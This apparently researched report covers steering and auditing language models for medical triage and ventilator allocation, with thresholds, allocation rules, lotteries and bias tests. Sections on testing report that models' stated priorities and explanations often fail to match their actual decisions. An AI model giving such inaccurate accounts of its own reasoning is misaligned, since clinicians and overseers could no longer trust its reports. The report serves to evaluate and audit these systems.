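When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to use a cost ratio of 5 or 10, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50 percent, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. They conclude that an implicit preference against over-referral explains much of the problem.

Whether that preference was wrong depends on how much worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary referral. By default, the other model families caught 94 to 100 percent of emergencies and raised false alarms in 12 to 28 percent of the other cases. A model at the worst end of both ranges would miss about 4 of the 64 emergencies and refer about 143 of the 512 other cases unnecessarily. ChatGPT Health missed 33 and referred about 51 unnecessarily. The more cautious model is better if a missed emergency is more than about 3.2 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. Most doctors would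 presumably set the ratio higher than that for a condition that can kill within hours.

The threshold does not fully explain the emergencies ChatGPT Health missed. At the same rate of false alarms, the service caught fewer emergencies than a threshold applied to GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have, so it may not have applied any single ratio consistently. The researchers could not reproduce the product because OpenAI has not disclosed its exact settings.

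The answer format is another possible explanation. In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) gave five models the same asthma case and either required a letter from A to D or allowed a free-text answer. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 trials with letters and in all 25 with free text. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the count rose from 0 to 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. With the original study's exact prompts, however, GPT-5.2 was right in all 32 responses and Claude Opus 4.6 in only 16, so the effect of the format depends heavily on the model and the wording.

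*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal states of three smaller open models. While a model was processing the case description, its internal state distinguished emergencies from other cases equally well in both formats. The signal was weaker just before the model produced its letter. Multiple choice lowered accuracy in one model and raised it in another. These findings support asking for the estimate separately, although a bare probability is also a constrained answer and could have its own distortions.

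### Default ratios and stated ratios

*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* recovered default ratios from six models, each at three levels of reasoning. The defaults ranged from moderate to strong weighting towards safety, depending on the model and the reasoning level. A hospital that changed only the reasoning setting could therefore change how cautiously its system refers patients.

A safety-weighted default offers limited reassurance, because the ratio compares a model's decisions with the model's own probabilities. Most of the models were poorly calibrated, meaning their probabilities did not match how often patients needed emergency care. Suppose that 30 percent of the patients to whom a model assigns a 10 percent risk need emergency care. If the model starts referring patients at 10 percent, its recovered ratio is 9, but the real risk at that threshold is 30 percent, which corresponds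 to a ratio of only about 2.3.

The researchers then stated seven ratios in plain language, from 1:100 to 100:1, and checked whether the decisions followed.

| Models | Response to the stated ratio |
|---|---|
| GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning | Followed it closely across most of the range |
| GPT-5.4 with minimal reasoning | Followed it closely |
| GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek models without reasoning | Changed little, whatever the ratio |
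| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, at every reasoning level | Moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios |

Stating the threshold itself, such as 9 percent, gave similar results.

Earlier experiments were less encouraging. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models four diagnostic tasks with the option to defer the decision, and asked each model how much weight it gave each possible mistake. The stated weights predicted only 24 to 58 percent of a model's decisions, while weights inferred from its choices predicted 61 to 82 percent. A hospital therefore cannot rely on a model to report its own priorities accurately.

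Yamin and colleagues also found that estimates and values are hard to separate in a prompt. When they added a probability to the case description to improve the estimate, the models decided more consistently but were less willing to defer, so their apparent values had changed too.

The wording of a ratio can matter as much as its size. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested whether four open models would label more patients as being at high risk of diabetes when missed cases were given more weight, and fewer when false alarms were. They tried three phrasings with each model. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing passed, and both paired a larger model with the original phrasing. Many of the others responded to a bigger number in much the same way whichever mistake it described.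 The models' internal states predicted diabetes about as well as conventional statistical methods do, so the models failed at combining the risk with the weight given to each mistake. These are older models that answered without written reasoning, and the July results suggest that stronger models do better.

### Applying the threshold in code

A hospital can avoid this problem by asking the model for a probability and using a short program to compare it with the threshold. The model then never receives the cost ratio, so it cannot misapply it.

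Poor calibration is still a problem, because 16.7 percent is the right threshold for a ratio of 5 only if the probabilities are accurate. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* suggests choosing the threshold using a modest sample of local cases that clinicians have reviewed. In this invented example, the hospital has set the ratio at 5 and compares three thresholds.

| Threshold on the model's probability | Missed emergencies | Unnecessary referrals | Total cost (5 × missed + unnecessary) |
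|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | 8 | 10 | 50 |
| 8% | 3 | 22 | 37 |
| 3% | 1 | 45 | 50 |

The hospital should use a lower threshold of 8 percent because its model understates risk, not because its values have changed. This threshold works only while the model still ranks patients well and its errors stay stable, so staff need to recalculate it periodically.

A confidence cut-off needs to be tested again for each new model. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) examined models that attach a probability to each answer and let a program accept answers rated at 90 percent or higher. With one model, about a quarter of the exam questions would have gone to a clinician, and 1.5 percent of the accepted answers were wrong. Another model made more errors at the same cut-off. The probabilities that smaller, locally run language models stated in words were poor at separating right answers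 from wrong ones, and changing the cut-off cannot fix that.

### From one patient to several

A cost ratio weighs two possible errors against each other for a single patient. It does not determine which of four patients should get the only ventilator, because all four may be far above any sensible threshold for emergency care.

A hospital could raise the threshold until the number of patients above it matched the number of beds. That would rank patients by how likely they are to need emergency care, which is close to sickest first. A hospital that wants to save the most lives needs the model to estimate each patient's chance of survival with and without the ventilator. A program can then apply the sample target for the four ventilator patients without any other judgment from the model.

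### Scoring options against a target

Some principles are harder to reduce to a probability. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces comparative regression, in which a language model scores every option on every attribute.

For each attribute, the prompt gives a definition, a scale from 0 to 100 and five similar examples with their scores. The model scores all the options together, with a sentence of reasoning for each. The program rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and measures how far each option lies from the target. With two attributes:

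- distance = √[(score 1 − target 1)² + (score 2 − target 2)²]

The system chooses the option with the smallest distance. Suppose the attributes are total benefit and priority to the worst off. The model gives "ventilator to B" scores of 0.9 and 0.2, and "ventilator to C" scores of 0.5 and 0.9.

| Target (benefit, worst off) | Distance for B | Distance for C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.4 | √(0.01 + 0.04) = 0.22 | √(0.09 + 0.25) = 0.58 | B |
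| 0.5, 1.0 | √(0.16 + 0.64) = 0.89 | √(0 + 0.01) = 0.10 | C |

The scores are the same in both rows, so the hospital can change its principle without running the model again, and anyone can check the arithmetic.

The distance rule penalises an option for exceeding its target, even on an attribute where more is better. If the target for benefit is 0.6 and two options are otherwise equal, an option scoring 0.5 beats one scoring 0.9. That makes sense for matching a person's profile, but a hospital would be giving up lives for no gain. It can avoid this by setting the target to 1 for anything it wants to maximise. The formula also treats a gap of 0.1 on one attribute as equal to a gap of 0.1 on another, which is itself a value judgment. Adams and colleagues suggest weighted attributes as future work.

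None of their tests involved triage. One set of questions came from the Moral Integrity Corpus, a collection of chatbot answers to moral questions from Reddit, and the other from HelpSteer2, a set of chatbot answers rated on qualities such as correctness and length. The table compares the method's average accuracy over a sample of targets with that of stating the target in the prompt and letting the model choose.

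| Questions | Model | Target in the prompt | Comparative regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Integrity Corpus | Llama, 3 billion parameters | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Moral Integrity Corpus | Llama, 70 billion parameters | 54.8% | 58.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama, 3 billion parameters | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama, 70 billion parameters | 57.2% | 68.4% |

In a harder test that covered every possible target and took a single answer per question, the smaller model's accuracy fell to about 55 percent. HelpSteer2 has two answers per question, so guessing would give 50 percent. The method does better than prompting, but a ventilator rule that was right 59 or even 68 percent of the time would be too inaccurate to use.

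Models that chose answers directly were more accurate when the target was high on every attribute than when it was low, probably because developers train them to prefer moral and helpful answers. With comparative regression, accuracy was similar for both kinds of target. A model's bias towards the "high" option has less effect when a formula makes the choice.

The separation is still only partial, because some of the value judgment has moved into the scoring. A score for "fairness" is not a medical estimate. Doctors can eventually check a predicted 60 percent chance of survival against what happens to similar patients, but nobody can check a fairness score of 60 that way. A hospital has little reason to use attribute scores where a principle can be stated in terms of survival, years or age.

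### Optimisers and learned rules

Another option is to write the values as a formula and let a computer search for the allocation policy that scores best. Li, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Fair Allocation of Healthcare Resources*, did this with reinforcement learning, in which a program makes many decisions in a simulation and adjusts itself to earn a higher reward. They used records of 11,773 intensive care admissions on ventilators at one US health system. Each day, the program decided which new patients would get the available machines. Its reward was, in effect:

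- reward = survivors − deaths − 0.1 × ventilators in use − 1,000 × racial imbalance

The imbalance is zero when the racial mix of patients who received ventilators matches the mix of all patients who needed one. It is usually tiny, so the weight of 1,000 has less effect than its size suggests. With two groups of equal size, a split of 52 to 48 percent among recipients gives an imbalance of about 0.0008 and a penalty of 0.8, slightly less than the penalty for one death. The hospital's trade-off between lives and racial parity is therefore explicit, although few people would recognise it in this form.

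The table shows results with 40 ventilators, when demand peaked at 85. Survival is the number of survivors as a share of those who would have survived with no shortage. The parity ratio is the lowest rate at which any racial group received ventilators, divided by the highest.

| Rule | Survival | Parity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 75.2% | 96.9% |
| Decision tree | 76.2% | 94.4% |
| Youngest first | 77.2% | 86.4% |
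| SOFA bands, then lottery | 80.9% | 92.4% |
| Points for SOFA and other illnesses, then age | 82.0% | 90.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, no fairness term | 84.8% | 86.9% |
| Reinforcement learning with fairness term | 85.4% | 95.2% |

Without the fairness term, 72 percent of Black patients and 84 percent of White patients received ventilators. With it, 80 percent of Black patients and 83 percent of White patients received them, and survival did not fall. A much larger weight on fairness led to more deaths.

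The main simulation assumes that every patient who is refused a ventilator dies. Under that assumption, a patient's gain from the ventilator equals the chance of surviving with it, so the program doesn't lower a patient's priority for being someone who would probably recover without it. Li and colleagues relaxed the assumption in a version with daily reassessment. The program beat the points rule by 2.1 percentage points when all refused patients died, but by only 0.2 when 10 percent did. This version still gave every refused patient the same risk of death, although in reality that risk varies between patients.

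People also cannot tell from the stated reward whom the program will choose, because the policy is a neural network. With the same number of ventilators, the program filled 82 percent of requests, compared with 76 percent for the lottery, most likely because it favoured patients who would need a ventilator for less time. The reward formula does not include disability, but favouring shorter use can disadvantage people who need a ventilator for longer because of a disability, which HHS has opposed. The program also keeps a running count of how many patients in each racial group have received ventilators, so a patient's chances could depend on the race of people who arrived earlier. An American hospital would need legal advice before using such a rule.

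*Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (2021) limits its triage rules to decision trees, so that a doctor can read a rule and object to a branch. It derives the rules from the records of 807 COVID-19 patients in New York City. The tree that Li and colleagues tested used body mass index, age and SOFA score, and saved barely more lives than a lottery. That comparison may understate how well the method works, because the tree was built from a different hospital's patients and sorted people into only two levels, with ties going to whoever arrived first.

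A written rule can also change with the size of the shortage. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) models two kinds of patient, vulnerable patients and healthier ones who gain more from a ventilator. In the model, treating the worst off first is optimal until the share of vulnerable patients passes a critical level, set by the supply of ventilators, after which it is optimal to treat those who gain most. For example, a hospital with four ventilators can rescue all of its vulnerable patients if there are three. If there are ten, at least six will go without under either policy, so the position of the very worst off stays the same. A prioritarian could object that helping four of the ten is still worth something. In practice, a wrong count of vulnerable patients could also reverse the priority order for everyone.

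### Drawing lots outside the model

Language models are poor at producing random choices, so a lottery needs a separate random number generator. *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* simulated a lottery with one ventilator for every two patients. Black, Hispanic and White patients each received ventilators almost exactly 50 percent of the time. Under the lottery, 36.3 percent of patients survived, compared with 38.0 percent under a SOFA rule and 39.2 percent under an age rule. For every 1,000 patients, that is 17 fewer survivors than under the SOFA rule and 29 fewer than under the age rule.

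A fair generator is not enough, because staff who dislike a result could run the draw again until the patient they prefer wins. An auditable draw could work as follows:

1. The program fixes the list of patients, their order and their odds, and records the time.
2. It takes the first number released after that time by a source that hospital staff cannot influence.
3. It converts the number into a winner by a published formula.
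4. It logs every draw, including cancelled ones, and the reason for any cancellation.

Suppose the hospital uses the lottery weighted by gain in survival for the four ventilator patients. It draws a random number between 0 and 1. A wins if the number is below 0.22, B if it is between 0.22 and 0.54, C if it is between 0.54 and 0.76, and D if it is higher. If the number is 0.58, C gets the ventilator, and C's family or an inspector can repeat the calculation.

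### What the model can still get wrong

Moving the values into a rule makes the estimates more important, because the rule acts on whatever numbers it receives. Under the sample target, B should get the ventilator. If the model puts D's chance of survival with the ventilator at 72 percent instead of 60, D's gain rises from 0.45 to 0.57, close enough to B's 0.60 to count as a tie. The program then holds a fair draw instead of giving B the ventilator, and B loses half the time. An estimate that is wrong for a whole group, as SOFA is for Black patients, would cause such errors systematically.

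The model can also mishandle the facts behind an estimate. In one asthma case, ChatGPT Health identified the patient's raised carbon dioxide, an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted it, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. Irrelevant remarks can also change the recommendation. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added statements in which family or friends played down the symptoms, the recommendation in borderline cases changed in 13.3 percent of responses, compared with 3.3 percent without such a statement. If the remark lowers the model's probability, a threshold in code will not correct the error.

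Adding test results and vital signs raised ChatGPT Health's overall accuracy from 54.6 to 77.9 percent, but the gain did not extend to emergencies. It missed the emergency in 18 of 32 responses with the extra data and in 15 of 32 without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

The person who prepares a model's input may already have done much of the triage. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) points out that even the "limited information" in a test of initial triage came from notes written by physicians. Patients don't know which details matter, and a model may not ask about what they leave out, even when it has the medical knowledge to do so. A probability based on an incomplete account can look just as precise as one based on a full examination.

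The list of possible answers can also cause errors. The rheumatology researchers removed the correct diagnosis from the options for nine conditions. For six of them, the program gave a wrong answer a probability of at least 90 percent and so would have accepted it. A triage system needs an option such as "not documented", and its developers need to check that the model uses it.

The quantity being estimated can itself contain a value judgment. In the ChatGPT Health cases, physicians sometimes agreed that a patient needed urgent attention but were unsure whether that meant an emergency department or a doctor within two days. Counting those cases as emergencies, and adding the textbook ones, raised the total from 64 to 640. "Needs emergency care" therefore includes a view about how much risk justifies a visit. A hospital can make more of that judgment itself by asking for the probability of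 a defined event, such as respiratory failure within 24 hours, and setting its own cost ratio for that event.

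## Testing whether the model follows the principle

Whether a hospital leaves the final choice to a model or uses the model only for estimates that feed a written rule, someone has to check which patients the finished system prioritizes. The model's own answer about which principle it followed is weak evidence, although asking would be the quickest check.

Kohane (2024), in *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, had three chatbots choose which of two patients a primary care doctor should see first. Kohane then gave them the list of principles from Persad and colleagues and asked which ones had guided their choices. One pair was a 43-year-old with breast cancer and a 71-year-old with Alzheimer's disease. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the cancer patient, Gemini Advanced chose the Alzheimer's patient, and all three cited favouring the worst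 off. If the same principle can justify choosing either patient afterwards, citing it doesn't show which rule the model used.

A model's explanation can contradict its decision. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, found that small models sometimes named one person in the answer line and then argued for the other. They used a second model to extract a final decision from each reply. If a hospital did the same, the second model would sometimes choose the patient, because it would have to settle which part of a contradictory reply to follow.

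A model's stated reason is more useful when the tester treats it as a prediction to test. Suppose a model says it chose patient B because the ventilator raises B's chance of survival the most. The tester can change the case so that B gains less than another patient, D, and ask again. If the model still picks B, the gain in survival did not decide the case. In the tests below, the tester also changes or repeats cases and records the model's choices.

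| Test | What the tester does | Failure it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Uses cases in which rival principles pick different patients | The model follows another principle |
| Consistency | Repeats cases and looks for circular preferences | The result depends on chance or on the order of comparisons |
| Irrelevant facts | Changes one fact that the principle excludes | The model gives weight to race, disability or wording |
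| Lotteries | Counts the winners over many draws | The odds are wrong, or the model never holds a draw |
| Updates | Repeats the other tests after any change | The new version decides differently |

### Agreement where principles diverge

A test case can show which principle a model follows only if a different patient would come first under the other principles. The four ventilator patients make a good case because each ranks first under a different rule. If B, who ranks first under the most-lives rule, were also the youngest and the sickest, a model could pass by following any of several rules.

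A test score can be misleading if it includes cases on which the chosen principle and another rule agree. Suppose both would give priority to the same patient in 80 of 100 cases. A model that follows the other rule perfectly will score 80 percent, which looks like a decent but imperfect attempt to follow the chosen principle. It will score zero on the remaining 20 cases, so testers should report those separately.

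They also need enough cases. In the *ALIGN* experiments, two models scored 64.3 percent on utilitarianism. That dataset has 21 utilitarian scenarios, and Ravichandran and colleagues ran each with a high and a low target, so the score corresponds to 27 correct answers out of 42. A rough 95 percent interval is:

- score ± 1.96 × √(score × (1 − score) ÷ number of answers)
- 0.643 ± 1.96 × √(0.643 × 0.357 ÷ 42) = 0.643 ± 0.145, or about 50 to 79 percent

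A model that ignored its target would score at the lower end, and a score at the upper end would be fairly good. The formula treats the 42 answers as independent, although each scenario supplied two of them. If the model never answered a scenario wrongly for both targets, allowing for the pairing narrows the interval to about 55 to 74 percent. This is better evidence that the instructions had some effect, but the interval is still wide. Llama 3.3 70B scored 73.8 percent, only four more correct answers, which is too few to show that it is easier to steer.

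To measure a score of around 80 percent to within 5 points, a tester needs about 250 cases. A hospital would want an error rate far below 20 percent. If a model makes no errors in *n* independent cases, its true error rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n*, so showing that it errs in less than 1 percent of cases takes about 300 cases without a mistake. A hospital with a precise rule can have a program generate the cases and calculate the answers, which makes 300 practical.

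Generated cases tend to be tidier than hospital records, so some should have missing or unusual data. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) found that language models handled such data better than conventional machine learning did in emergency triage. A model that outperforms conventional machine learning could still switch principles when a survival estimate is missing.

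### Consistency between runs

Kohane's study is an early attempt to measure agreement and consistency together. In July 2024, Kohane had GPT-4o write 1,800 short patient descriptions and drew 200 pairs from them. One physician, Kohane, decided which patient in each pair should be seen first. Three chatbots judged the same pairs three times each, then did so again after reading Kohane's decisions on 100 other pairs.

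The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance and negative for anything worse. Kohane combined two changes in kappa into an Alignment Compliance Index:

- index = (agreement after − agreement before) + λ × (consistency after − consistency before)

Agreement is the average kappa between a model's runs and the physician. Consistency is the average kappa between the model's own runs. The weight λ determines how much consistency counts, and Kohane set it to 1.

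| Model | Agreement before examples | Agreement after | Consistency before | Consistency after | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.17 | 0.26 | −0.14 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Gemini Advanced | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.01 | −0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.09 | −0.16 | −0.37 |

The examples helped GPT-4o and made the other two worse on both counts. Before the examples, the models agreed with the physician much less on pairs the physician considered hard (kappas of 0.01 to 0.11) than on easy ones (0.22 to 0.34). These models are long out of date, and Kohane warned against using the results to rank them. The experiment still shows why a tester should measure a model before and after steering it.

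The index itself can mislead. In another run, Kohane told the models to choose by the number of quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs) that seeing each patient first would save. GPT-4o's agreement with the physician fell from 0.17 to 0.09, but its consistency rose from −0.14 to 1.00:

- index = (0.09 − 0.17) + (1.00 − (−0.14)) = −0.08 + 1.14 = 1.06, or 1.07 in Kohane's own calculation

This was the highest score in the study, even though the model's decisions had moved further from the physician's. The index would have been positive even with λ at 0.1. A hospital should report consistency and agreement separately, so that a rise in the first cannot hide a fall in the second.

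The lower agreement doesn't show that GPT-4o disobeyed, either, because the physician had not chosen by QALYs. A physician might see an 80-year-old with worsening heart failure before a 40-year-old with untreated high cholesterol, while a model maximising QALYs might correctly choose the 40-year-old. That choice would be marked wrong against the physician's answers. The task added to the problem, because most patients lose almost no QALYs from a one-day delay and the models could not answer "tie". To test the instruction, Kohane would have needed to calculate the QALYs at stake for each patient and mark the models against those figures. A hospital will make the same mistake if it changes its rule but keeps marking the model against answers based on the old one.

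A smaller experiment shows why it helps to change the rule when testing a model. Kohane used 20 pairs of patients drawn from groups with increasingly serious illnesses, and Claude matched the physician's order perfectly. Kohane then changed the rule so that anyone with eye pain came first. Claude's agreement was 0.31 both before and after it saw examples, and all its runs were identical. Its earlier perfect score probably came from a default that happened to match the first rule.

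### Circular rankings

With many patients waiting, a hospital might have the model compare two at a time and build a ranking from the results. These comparisons may form a cycle. Suppose there is one ventilator, and the model ranks B above A, A above D, and D above B. If staff compare A with B first, then the winner with D, D gets the ventilator. If they compare B with D first, then the winner with A, A gets it. A rule that gives every patient a different score cannot produce a cycle, so finding one shows that the model is not applying such a rule reliably.

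Pokharel and colleagues measure this with the coefficient of consistency, which statisticians introduced in 1940:

- coefficient = 1 − (circular triples found ÷ largest possible number of circular triples)

Four patients form four triples, and at most two of them can be circular. If C loses to everyone and the other three form a circle, the coefficient is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. In large groups, the coefficient is roughly 1 minus four times the share of circular triples, so random choices score about 0.

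The researchers tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 500 emergency patients. They also ran each comparison process twice to see whether it produced the same ranking. The table also includes their results for families seeking homeless services, where the two measures differed more clearly.

| Model | Coefficient, emergency patients | Pairs in the same order in both runs | Coefficient, families | Pairs in the same order in both runs |
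|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.90 | 95% | 0.87 | 94% |
| DeepSeek | 0.84 | 95% | 0.82 | 94% |
| Qwen | 0.82 | 95% | 0.79 | 97% |

Qwen had the most circular preferences but also the most stable ranking of families, so a hospital that checked only stability would have chosen the model that contradicted itself most. Each run compared a random 40 percent of the pairs, so some of the disagreement between runs comes from sampling. Adding comparisons reduces the disagreement due to sampling but does not remove the contradictions. Pokharel and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a small sample and making every possible comparison, which is 435 comparisons for 30 patients.

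A model with a consistent prejudice would pass this test. A model that follows its rule can also fail it if the rule allows ties. The sample target for the ventilator treats gains in survival within five percentage points of the highest as equal. If three patients with gains of 60, 56 and 52 points are compared two at a time, the first ties with the second and the second ties with the third, but the first beats the third. If the draws that break the ties favour the second patient over the first and the third over the second, the model's choices form a circle and it fails the test. For such a rule, the tester should show the model all the patients at once or leave near-ties out of the test.

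### Facts that should not matter

A tester can check whether a model gives weight to a fact the principle excludes by writing two versions of a case that differ only in that fact. Recent experiments of this kind mostly use the Emergency Severity Index, an American scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). They therefore test ordinary triage, where everyone eventually gets care, and their results may not apply to a ventilator shortage.

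In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) created 9,346 pairs from the records of a Boston emergency department by changing each patient's gender and first name. The last two columns below are calculated from their overall rates and ratios.

| Model | Pairs with different ratings | Woman rated less urgent | Man rated less urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 21.0% | 22.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 6.1% | 6.6% |
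| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% |

Nemotron's ratings changed most often, but DeepSeek had the clearest bias. In the chest pain cases, it rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man less urgent in 10.

Some of these changes are probably noise. When Young and Matthews gave Gemini 499 identical cases twice, only two ratings changed, but they did not repeat this check with the other models. In another experiment, they removed name, age and gender, which should have left the two versions of each case almost identical. Nemotron's ratings still differed in 63.5 percent of pairs and DeepSeek's in 11.9 percent, although DeepSeek's differences no longer favoured men. Nemotron's main problem is therefore probably inconsistency. DeepSeek may be about as noisy as its overall rate of changes suggests and also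 have a real bias against women.

Comparing admission rates would not have revealed the bias of DeepSeek, the most biased of the five models. Among patients it gave the same urgency rating, the hospital had admitted men and women at rates within 1.3 percentage points of each other.

In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) added a single line to each of 352 children's emergency cases, stating a fact such as the child's race, insurance or housing. They instructed the models to ignore such facts. Across the nine models stable enough to test, the added lines changed between 5.3 and 41.2 percent of ratings. Some of the added facts, such as arrival by ambulance, could be medically relevant, so this range overstates bias.

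Adding a line can also change the rating, whatever the line says. In Qwen2.5-7B, a line describing the child as White changed 15.9 percent of ratings and one describing the child as Black changed 19.0 percent, so most of the second figure cannot be evidence of bias against Black children. Comparing two added lines with each other is fairer. A line saying that the family spoke English made the rating more urgent in 4.8 percent of cases, compared with 17.1 percent for a line saying that they needed an interpreter.

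A model that ignored all added facts would pass a bias test but be useless for triage. Aljohani and colleagues also checked that the steadiest model, a version of Qwen2.5-7B they had trained on triage cases, was not ignoring everything new. When they added that the child was having a seizure, the model gave a more urgent rating in every case.

Only the pairs in which the answer changes show the direction of a bias. Suppose a tester runs 400 pairs that differ only in whether the patient uses a wheelchair, and the answer changes in 24. The wheelchair user gets lower priority in 18 of those and higher priority in 6. If there were no bias, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2 percent of the time, so the tester should investigate.

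Small tests can easily miss a bias. If a fact changes 2 percent of decisions, a test with 100 pairs has a 13 percent chance of finding no changes. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant demographic bias in ChatGPT Health, but they note that their confidence intervals were wide, so the finding offers limited reassurance.

The direction of bias can also vary with the group and the task. *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports an experiment in which nine models recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times as often as was clinically indicated. *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) found that models were 12.2 percentage points less likely to refer Black transgender women for mental health care than patients with no such description.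 A tester should therefore look for changes in both directions.

### Near-ties, wording and order

Irrelevant facts have the most influence when patients are nearly equal. In *Same Facts, Different Updates*, Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) asked four models to divide a recommendation between two patients in percentages. Person A had an 85 percent chance of successful treatment and Person B 82.5 percent, and both would gain about 20 QALYs if it worked. The researchers then added a difference between them, such as B being the main carer for a relative when A was not. Recommendations moved towards B when B was a carer, a parent or poorer, and away from B when B was older. The added facts made no meaningful difference when the gap in success rates was 25 points, so a test with only clear-cut cases would have missed their influence.

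The hospital's rule determines the right answer in a near-tie. If these success rates were gains in survival, 85 and 82.5 percent would count as a tie under the sample target and be settled by a draw. With B at 78.75 percent, the other figure that Gibson and colleagues used, A should get priority without a draw. Who is a carer should not matter in either case.

Loaded wording strengthened some of the effects. With phrases such as "disadvantaged background" instead of "lower-income background", GPT-5-mini switched its preference to B in nearly every run. Patients' writing style may also matter. Medical Economics' *Even a small typo can throw off AI medical advice* reports an MIT study in which changes to the style of patients' messages made models 7 to 9 percent more likely to recommend managing the problem at home.

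A separate test should check whether the order of the patients affects the model's choice. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) presented each of 100 pairs of patients twice, with the order reversed the second time. A model that picks the first patient listed both times is choosing by position, but if it picks the same person both times, position did not decide the choice.

Attempts to remove a bias need testing too. In the *EQUITRIAGE* experiment, an instruction to be fair raised Mistral's rate of changed ratings from 12.7 to 34.3 percent and nearly quadrupled GPT-4.1-Nano's. Step-by-step reasoning raised the rate in four of the five models. Deleting demographic details is not a complete solution because other parts of a record can contain clues to them. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) studied how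 these clues can influence triage.

### Testing for disability bias

None of these triage experiments changed only a patient's disability, although disability discrimination is the main legal concern with American triage protocols. The closest test, in the study by Aljohani and colleagues, used a line about psychiatric history. A line reporting a psychiatric diagnosis with a past hospital stay made Qwen2.5-7B's rating more urgent in 14.2 percent of cases, compared with 2.6 percent for a line saying that the child had no such history. A more urgent rating favours these patients in an emergency department, but the same association between psychiatric history and severe illness could count against them where a rule gives priority to those likely to survive.

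Evidence from a hiring experiment suggests that the risk is real. In *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (2025), language models chose candidates without disabilities more often than equally qualified candidates with them. The models often assumed that a disabled candidate would need accommodations or struggle to adapt. Doctors are not a safe benchmark, since *Disability Bias in Patient Prioritization* (2026) links physicians' negative attitudes towards disabled people to the use of non-medical considerations when setting priorities.

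A hospital would need two sets of disability cases, because a model that ignored disability entirely would pass only one of them. In the first set, the disability has no bearing on the principle, so the model can ignore it. For example, a deaf patient and a hearing patient with the same chance of survival should get the same priority. In the second set, the disability distorts a score, and the model should correct for it. The alert patient with cerebral palsy, whose SOFA score is 8 only because of the coma scale, should get the same priority as someone with the same acute illness and a score of 6.

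### Counting the winners of a lottery

Since a lottery has no single right answer, the tester has to repeat the same case and count how often each patient wins. A model set to always give its most likely answer, as in the *ALIGN* experiments, will choose the same patient each time.

The number of draws needed depends on how small a bias the tester wants to catch. For two patients with equal claims, where one actually wins with probability *p*:

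- draws needed ≈ [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*))) ÷ (*p* − 0.5)]²

This gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting the bias (its power) and a 5 percent chance of wrongly failing a fair lottery.

| Actual chance of the favoured patient | Draws needed |
|---|---|
| 85% | 14 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 783 |

In 194 draws of a fair lottery, the first patient has about a 95 percent chance of winning between 84 and 110 times. A count outside that range is a reason to investigate. More complicated odds take more draws to check. In the lottery weighted by gain in survival, the four ventilator patients have chances of 22, 32, 22 and 24 percent, and it takes roughly 400 draws to tell those odds from an equal 25 percent each.

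Draws can produce the right totals without being random. A program that alternated between two patients would give each exactly half the wins, but staff could predict the next winner. In 194 fair draws, the winner changes from one draw to the next about 97 times, whereas alternation produces 193 changes. The tester should also reverse the order of the patients and count the wins separately for each order. If the first patient listed wins 60 percent of the time, and half the tests use each order, both patients will win about half the draws overall, but whoever writes the list could still improve a patient's odds by putting them first.

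If an outside random number generator picks the winner, the tester can check the generator separately. The model then needs to call for a draw in the right cases and include the right patients. The most useful test cases are close to the rule's boundary. Under the sample target, the model should call for a draw when two patients' gains differ by four percentage points and choose the patient with the larger gain when they differ by six.

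### Repeating the tests after an update

These results apply only to the version that the hospital tested. Adding a line changed 16.0 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's ratings, and further training on triage cases cut that share to 5.3 percent. An update for another purpose could raise it, and the hospital might not know that the developer had made one.

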